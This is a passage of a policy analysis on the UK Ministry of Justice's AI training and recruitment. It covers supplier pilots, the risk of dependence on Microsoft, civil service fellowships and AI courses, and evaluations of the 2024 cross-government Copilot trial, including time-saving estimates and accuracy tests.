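Taught by Humans won its work through a "Reverse Pitch", a contest that the ministry ran with the Department for Work and Pensions. The departments presented their problems and small businesses proposed solutions. According to the Ministry of Justice, 34 businesses took part over three days in Leeds, London and Manchester, along with 203 stakeholders and 57 subject experts.

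One problem was how to train prison and probation staff more efficiently while they did demanding jobs. Taught by Humans received a three-month contract to develop and pilot an interactive AI learning platform. The ministry did not give the contract's value in its plan.

The platform used AI to teach skills other than using AI. A new prison officer might practise searching a cell with it, for example, without learning how to check a chatbot's answer. The company may also have taught people to use AI, since James wrote in June 2025 that Taught by Humans and Pair had brought "fresh, practical approaches to enabling our people with AI".

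It is unclear what came of the platform. The ministry had awarded the contract by July 2025, so the three months probably ended that autumn at the latest. The case studies in the ministry's September 2026 review include neither the company nor a learning platform for staff.

Under the plan, the ministry would extend a contract after such a pilot only if the product had shown "tangible value". The platform may have failed that test, or the ministry may have liked it but lacked the money to continue. It could also be in use without appearing among the selected case studies. A short published evaluation would also have helped the other 33 businesses, since the ministry presented the contest as a way for small companies to win government work.

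### Pair and the Women in AI network

Pair, which writes its name as PAIR, helps organisations get their employees to use AI. The invitation to the Justice AI Unit's *Women in AI*, an event Pair held with the ministry, describes Pair's product as an "AI adoption platform". Pair's work therefore seems closer to AI training than does the platform Taught by Humans was developing. James did not say what Pair taught the ministry's staff, how many took part or what they learned.

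The Justice AI Unit launched the Women in AI network with Pair. In *Why we launched Women in AI*, which the unit published on 23 July 2026, Blake explained that women are underrepresented in many of the jobs and discussions that shape AI, and that those already working in the field do not always have a chance to meet. The network is open to anyone who supports its aims.

The launch was an evening event in London, with a half-hour panel on careers, 15 minutes of questions and a drinks reception. The speakers included women who had come to AI from business, journalism and frontline work. Blake wrote that together they showed there is no single route into AI.

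Women in AI is a professional network rather than a course. It could still help with recruitment, for example if a probation officer met someone there who had moved into AI from a similar job. The unit has not reported how many people have joined or whether any have changed jobs as a result.

The event also shows how a supplier's role can widen. Of the five speakers on the invitation, one worked for Pair and another for OpenAI. Their presence is not improper, and both could give useful career advice. But companies that know officials socially may hear about the ministry's needs before their competitors, which is a reason to keep such events open to other suppliers.

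### The argument about dependence

People trained on one company's product may learn that product better than they learn judgement. Suppose a court clerk learns in a Copilot session which menu produces a summary in Word and how to turn a chain of emails into a list of tasks. Much of this will be useless if the ministry switches to another assistant. But if she also learns to check each sentence of a summary against the original document, she can do that with any assistant.

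Stotles' *AI Digital Capability Contract*, a copy of a procurement notice, describes an example of such training at the Home Office, a programme to help staff use AI "safely, responsibly and effectively". The programme pursues this general aim through Microsoft 365 Copilot and two related Microsoft products.

Such training can also make it harder to change supplier, because staff get used to one assistant, managers write instructions for it, and teams build their own tools around it. Retraining each of the ministry's 95,000 staff for an hour would take about 12,700 working days in total. Rewriting the instructions and rebuilding the tools would take more time.

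Staff need to know the tools they have. A probation officer, for example, has to know which assistant the ministry has approved for personal information and which files it can open. These details vary between products, and a mistake could expose a victim's address. Practice with one product can also teach skills that apply to others.

The ministry uses AI tools from several suppliers, including Copilot and ChatGPT, as well as its own Justice Transcribe. It said in the plan that it would support a range of coding assistants, including open-source ones. It relies on these suppliers to very different degrees. All staff have the basic Copilot, while the agreement with OpenAI began with 2,500 users. The first year of ChatGPT cost about 1% of the average annual cost of the Microsoft subscriptions, although those cover much more than AI.

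The ministry's principle of "build or buy once, use many times" could increase dependence further. It avoids paying for the same thing twice, but more staff then rely on each product. The ministry promised to favour tools that work with one another, which would make each one easier to replace.

In a footnote to the plan, the ministry wrote that it considers all suppliers "fairly and equitably in line with procurement guidance". A department can still become dependent on a company that won its contract fairly, and the competition may also be narrow. The £332.6 million contract was to supply Microsoft subscriptions, so resellers could compete for it, but Google could not have won it with its own office software.

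A pilot can give a supplier an advantage too. The ministry noted in its order form for ChatGPT that a pilot of the "winning solution" was already in place and that introducing it needed no extra work. The ministry redacted its specification, so it is unclear whether other AI products could compete. Any competing product would probably have needed more setup.

The ministry seems more at risk of being locked in to Microsoft than to OpenAI. It committed to ChatGPT for only one year, and the order form includes no termination payment. Microsoft supplies the ministry's office software and cloud services, and its engineers are now helping to design new tools. The academy adds little to this dependence, at least for the technical interns, because they use Python, which is free and works with many companies' products.

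### How to test the argument

The ministry could test the effect on judgement fairly cheaply, because it already has two assistants. It could train one group of staff on Copilot and a similar group in general AI skills, then ask both to find errors planted in summaries from Copilot and ChatGPT. If the Copilot group found as many errors in the ChatGPT summaries as the other group did, its skills would have carried over. If it found fewer, the result would support the critics. The results for the Copilot summaries would show whether staff with only general training struggled with the tool they use every day.

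Judging how hard it would be for the ministry to switch suppliers requires different evidence: how long staff take to learn a new assistant, how much it costs to rebuild tools, and what price the ministry has to accept when its Microsoft subscriptions come up for renewal in 2029. A higher price would not by itself prove that the ministry depends on Microsoft, because the software may have improved. It would be more worrying if the ministry found a better or cheaper alternative but could not afford to move.

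The ministry set no performance indicators in the ChatGPT order form, so the contract will not provide this evidence. The ministry's continuing evaluations of ChatGPT might provide it, if they cover training and the cost of changing supplier as well as time saved. The ministry could also publish its training materials, which would show how much of the teaching covers particular products.

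## AI skills and recruitment schemes across the civil service

The Ministry of Justice competes for AI specialists with other parts of government and private companies. Its staff can take training the government offers to every department.

### Fellowships for experienced specialists

The No. 10 Innovation Fellowship, which inspired the ministry's own, began in 2021. Fellows stay for six to 12 months, sometimes longer, and work in small teams on technically difficult projects that they can finish within a year. One early project used real-time data to help protect vulnerable children, according to UKAuthority, a news site about public sector technology. For the second round, the organisers looked mainly for specialists in AI and automation.

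The No10 Innovation Fellowship had attracted 14 people since its launch, according to its page *Meet Our Fellows*. All had taken a break from careers in large technology companies, start-ups or universities. The count may be out of date, because the page still refers to the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in February 2025. Even so, the Justice AI Academy's five advertised places in two years are not unusually few for this kind of scheme.

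Effective Altruism's job-board listing *No10 Innovation Fellowship* gives salaries of £85,000 to £200,000. The bottom of that range is about twice what an academy intern earns, and the top is more than twice what the ministry pays its most senior forward deployed engineers in London. The roles listed include forward deployed engineers, so No. 10 may be competing with the ministry for the same people, although its posts are temporary and the ministry's are permanent.

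Fellows can also come on secondment, with their employer continuing to pay them. The No10 Innovation Fellowship reimburses the employer up to £85,000, and the employer has to cover any salary above that. The government can evidently fund competitive pay for a few people for a short time, whereas the academy recruits people at the start of their careers.

The Open-Source AI Fellowship began in January 2026 and lasts 12 months, so its first fellows have almost finished their time in government. Meta gave $1 million for the scheme to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The fellows work with the Incubator for AI, the government team whose general tool for writing up meetings led to Justice Transcribe.

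Government Transformation's *AI fellows to help Whitehall accelerate public service transformation* names five fellows. Four are academics, from Surrey, King's College London, York and Manchester, and the fifth is a senior data scientist at the Turing Institute. The government had invited applications from the UK's best AI engineers, but none of the five came from a technology company. Universities generally pay less than technology companies, so the government can afford academics more easily.

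Some fellows work on software that analyses photographs and video to help councils decide which repairs to do first. Other projects are for defence and national security, where a system may have to run offline. Prisons without Wi-Fi also need software that works offline, but none of the announced projects is for prisons.

The UK government said the fellows would use open-source models such as Meta's Llama. A department can download such a model and run it on its own computers, which avoids per-user fees and keeps confidential papers inside the organisation. Meta may benefit if officials get used to its models and choose them again. This concern does not apply to the academy because it has no known outside funder.

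The government also promised to open-source everything the fellows develop, so outsiders should be able to examine the code. The ministry made no such promise about its interns' projects.

| Scheme | Who it is for | Length | Pay or funding | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice AI Academy | Students and graduates | 6 months | £40,014 to £42,859 a year | 5 places advertised |
| No. 10 Innovation Fellowship | Mostly experienced technologists | 6 to 12 months | £85,000 to £200,000 a year | 14 fellows by 2025 |
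| Open-Source AI Fellowship | AI experts | 12 months | $1 million from Meta | 5 fellows |

If the Turing Institute spent the whole grant on the five fellows, it spent $200,000 (roughly £150,000) on each for a year. An academy intern receives about £26,000 in pay and pension for six months. The difference mostly reflects experience, since a professor of computer vision can be useful from the first week without the mentor an intern needs.

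### Apprenticeships and graduate schemes

Central government also recruits beginners, on a much larger scale than the academy. Mian (2026), then the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed these schemes in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine whether the government spends money well. TechTrack offers digital apprenticeships, and the Digital Fast Stream recruits graduates into jobs such as data science, software engineering and product management. DSIT also planned to pilot placements for experienced people returning to work as senior software developers.

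TechTrack is due to train 2,000 apprentices by 2030, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of an earlier letter from Mian. The academy has advertised five places so far, so it cannot add much to the supply of digital staff across government.

None of the schemes in Mian's July letter is a short AI internship for students and graduates. The Fast Stream is the closest, but its roles cover digital work in general. The academy would better suit a graduate who wants to try AI work in the public sector for six months without first choosing a civil service career.

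Mian's earlier letter also helps explain why interns may struggle to stay. He warned that departments "may be unable to recruit permanent digital staff" even when they have a clear need and the money, and may continue to rely on contractors instead. He suggested exempting early-career schemes from limits on staff numbers.

If the ministry has reached a limit on permanent staff, it cannot offer an academy intern a job, even if she has built a useful tool and the Justice AI Unit has the money to keep her. Exempting only internships from the limit would let the ministry take more interns but would not help it hire them permanently. Mian did not say which departments faced such limits, so it is unclear whether they have affected the academy.

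### One hour of AI training for everyone

One Big Thing is an annual campaign to teach all civil servants about one subject. In 2025 the subject was AI, under the title AI for All, which the ministry also uses for its own campaign. The course has four 15-minute modules. Civil servants take it online, and each department has its own hub with guidance on the AI tools its staff may use, according to the Civil Service.

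The first module explains what AI is and gives examples of how the government already uses it, according to HMRC's *One Big Thing*. The Cabinet Office, which developed the module, wanted staff to try AI in their own work after learning the essentials. Civil Service World's *All civil servants to get AI training* reported that the Cabinet Office hoped to give everyone a "working-level" knowledge of AI.

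An hour is enough to cover the basic warnings about chatbots, but much too short to teach someone to check a summary of a long witness statement.

Earlier campaigns reached a large part of the civil service. Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing* (2025) reports that 212,000 civil servants spent more than half a million hours learning about data in 2023, an average of at least two hours and 20 minutes each. The 2024 campaign, on innovation, reached 160,000.

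The figures for the AI course are much less impressive at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, where 13.2% of employees had completed the first part, a 15-minute module, according to National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training*. That is about 9,500 people, based on HMRC's December 2025 headcount of 72,258. But 25,549 had received training in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Staff may have preferred to learn about a tool they could use straight away, or HMRC may have promoted that training more. The figure for One Big Thing may also have risen since.

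The HMRC figure is a poor guide to how many Ministry of Justice staff took the course, because tax officials mostly work at computers and many prison officers do not. The ministry also had its own training to promote at the time.

For the government's national campaign to improve AI skills, DSIT's *AI Skills Boost* gives a much larger total of 1,001,147 courses completed between June 2025 and January 2026. The total includes One Big Thing and courses that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Barclays gave their customers and employees. It counts courses rather than people and has no breakdown, so it does not show how many civil servants learned anything about AI.

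Civil servants who want more than an introduction can use Get Tech Certified, which offers free courses from technology companies and leads to recognised certificates. According to Beyond the Vote, it had 10,000 learners and awarded 1,132 certificates in its first three months, about one for every nine learners, though many may still have been studying. But in July, Mian listed the programme among those still to launch, so the earlier figures may come from a trial version.

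### The cross-government Copilot trial

The best-known evidence on AI assistants in the civil service comes from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid version of the assistant, from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Ministry of Justice was one of 12 organisations that took part. The organisations gave licences to 20,000 employees, with at least 1,000 in each. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

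The Government Digital Service (GDS) surveyed participants near the end of the trial and asked them to estimate their average daily time saving, rather than timing their work. They chose from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. GDS used the middle of each range but counted everyone in the highest range as saving 60 minutes. This was cautious, because it treated even a two-hour saving as one hour.

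The sample is a bigger problem, because the people who replied seem to have been unusually keen users. GDS received 7,115 replies, equal to about 36% of the licences. Only 2% of respondents had not used Copilot at all, but Microsoft's usage records show that, for most of the trial, about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days.

If everyone who did not reply saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licences would be about nine minutes a day. That assumption is too pessimistic, since many busy people ignore surveys about tools they like. The true average of people's own estimates is probably between nine and 26 minutes.

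Of the participants, 82% would not have wanted to go back to working without the assistant. Staff with dyslexia and other accessibility needs were some of the most positive. But policy teams complained that it handled nuance poorly, and one human resources employee worried about mistakes in handling staff grievances. Staff in professions that were less familiar with AI and less confident in using it also saved less time. Better training might help them, but their work may be less suited to AI.

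The trial provides little evidence about the most junior jobs. Administrative assistants, the lowest civil service grade, sent only 14 of the 7,115 replies. A court office that employs administrative assistants would need to run its own test before assuming that they could save 26 minutes a day.

The ministry's figure of about 30 minutes a day may be based partly on the same trial, in which case it is not independent confirmation.

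### A closer look at one department

The Department for Business and Trade also took part in the trial and ran its own evaluation. It had 1,000 licences over almost exactly the same three months, so its users were probably a subset of the 20,000. Its report is best read as a closer look at about a twentieth of the users covered by the broader survey.

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its M365 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked both groups to keep a diary for a week in November 2024, according to the department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The department analysed 300 diaries, a response rate of 32%.

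It then made two corrections that GDS had not made. The department counted the time spent as a loss if someone did not use what Copilot produced, or if they had done the task only because Copilot made it possible. For example, suppose an official spends half an hour generating a picture for a presentation, estimates that drawing it herself would have taken two hours, and then leaves it out. The department would count half an hour lost instead of an hour and a half saved.

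The corrections cut the average saving on data analysis from two hours a task to 0.6 hours, and on summarising research from 1.6 hours to 0.8. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. Drafting documents held up best, with a saving of 1.3 hours a task.

Multiplying each corrected average by the number of tasks gives about 610 hours for the 300 diaries. That is roughly two hours a week for each person, or 24 minutes a working day. Without the corrections, the same calculation gives more than 50 minutes. The department's corrected figure is therefore close to the 26 minutes in the larger trial, although it still relies on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

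To check the guesses, the department watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot do short tasks. An analyst who did not know which group had done the work scored its accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
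| Making PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users produced summaries faster and more accurately. They also produced slides faster, but the slides were much worse, and the team would have lost time overall if a colleague had spent ten minutes correcting them. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had recorded a time saving for data analysis.

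Only 11 people took part, so one unusually skilled or careless person could change any of these results. The department used them only to supplement the diaries. But they show how a person can honestly report a time saving that a manager would not recognise. Someone who makes slides in 11 minutes notices the speed, but may not notice the errors or know how long a colleague spends correcting them.

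The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. However, it said that productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it, so this is not evidence that Copilot failed. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it. Some users spent the saved time on policy work, and others spent it on training or a lunchtime walk.

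Lawyers and policy staff found Copilot less suitable than people in human resources and communications did. One person who dealt with legal text said it was important that "every word is right". Exact wording also matters in much of the work in courts.

### Whether training made a difference

The Department for Business and Trade also compared users by how much training they had done. Those who had spent at least two hours learning Copilot on their own were more satisfied with it and more likely to recommend it. The department's formal sessions had no clear effect until people had done at least five hours, and even then the evidence was weak. In interviews, some users described the sessions as introductory and not very relevant to their jobs.

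Enthusiasts may have practised more, and satisfaction does not measure skill. In the diaries, 22% of respondents said they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, and another 11% were unsure.

Still, the result raises doubts about a campaign that relies on an hour of general modules. It suggests that the ministry could get more from its AI for All hub by giving a probation team two hours to try the assistant on the team's own reports, with a trainer to help check its output. The ministry could test this by comparing the two approaches on similar teams.

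Some users in the department were also unsure of the difference between Microsoft 365 Copilot and the basic Copilot Chat, and some held back because they worried about entering sensitive information. Ministry of Justice staff use the same two products and could easily have the same difficulty.

### Newer evidence

Both evaluations tested Copilot as it was in late 2024. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the poor results for slides and spreadsheets in particular may no longer hold. However, better models do not make people's estimates of the time they have saved more accurate.

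A trial of AI tools for programmers reported a larger benefit than the Copilot trial. More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 public bodies tried coding assistants from Microsoft and Google and saved an average of 56 minutes a day, according to *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025). This trial is more relevant than the Copilot trial to the academy's technical interns and the ministry's engineers, but less relevant to the probation officers and clerks who use their software.

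The 2025 Civil Service People Survey, published in February 2026, covered a much wider group than the Copilot trial, and 27% of respondents said that AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*). The trial's figure of 26 minutes a day comes to more than two hours a week, so most civil servants were saving much less time than the trial's participants. Many did not have the paid version of Copilot, and some had jobs in which an assistant could do little. The survey results are also people's own estimates, but they are probably a better guide to the effect on an ordinary workforce than a trial of keen users.

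### What MPs have found about the skills shortage

The Public Accounts Committee has raised the shortage of AI skills several times. In its March 2025 report, *Use of AI in Government*, the committee said a lack of digital skills was worsening other problems, such as old computer systems and poor data. Of the government's 72 riskiest old systems, 21 still had no money for repairs. The committee doubted that DSIT's planned reforms would close the skills gap when earlier attempts had failed.

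Mulgrew's figure of a 35% pay gap for digital specialists may come from the same committee. According to The Stack's *UK gov’s AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*, the committee's figure was for technical architects, who design large computer systems. The gap for other staff, including the ministry's engineers, may be larger or smaller.

In October 2025 the committee found that patchy skills had led to uneven use of AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Skills gaps harming public sector AI adoption, warns UK spending watchdog* (2025). It wanted better AI training for the more than 290,000 civil servants in operational delivery, the profession that includes caseworkers and other frontline staff. It warned that buying technology would not make them "magically more productive", as quoted in Government Transformation's *PAC urges government to upskill Civil Servants in AI*.

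In a House of Commons letter of 5 March 2026, the committee's chair again listed a lack of skills among the obstacles to benefiting from AI. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026) likewise wrote in *Rewiring the state: Delivering digital government* that the public sector needed more of the right people. It also criticised optimistic forecasts, such as a supposed saving of £45 billion a year from digital technology, for confusing and demoralising civil servants.

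In July, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, called for more cross-government support to help departments improve their workforce planning in general (Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (2026)).

The government's main response to the skills shortage is to aim for digital, data and cyber security specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, compared with about 5% in 2026. A department of 95,000 people that started at the average would need about 4,750 more specialists. But the target does not distinguish AI from other digital work, so the government could reach it without hiring enough people who can build or test AI systems. Mian told the Public Accounts Committee that the government did "not have clear AI demand forecasts". Without a forecast, nobody can tell how large the shortage is or whether reaching 10%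 would end it.

Mian promised a digital workforce strategy by the third quarter of 2026/27 (October to December 2026) and pay reforms by March 2027. The pay reforms could help the ministry keep technical interns and engineers, but GDS does not control departments' pay or hiring.

A week after Mian's letter, the new Prime Minister merged DSIT with the Department for Business and Trade and moved digital policy to the culture department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the change raised questions about where GDS would go. In May, Mian had already cited reorganisation and a lack of resources when he postponed action on five of the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).
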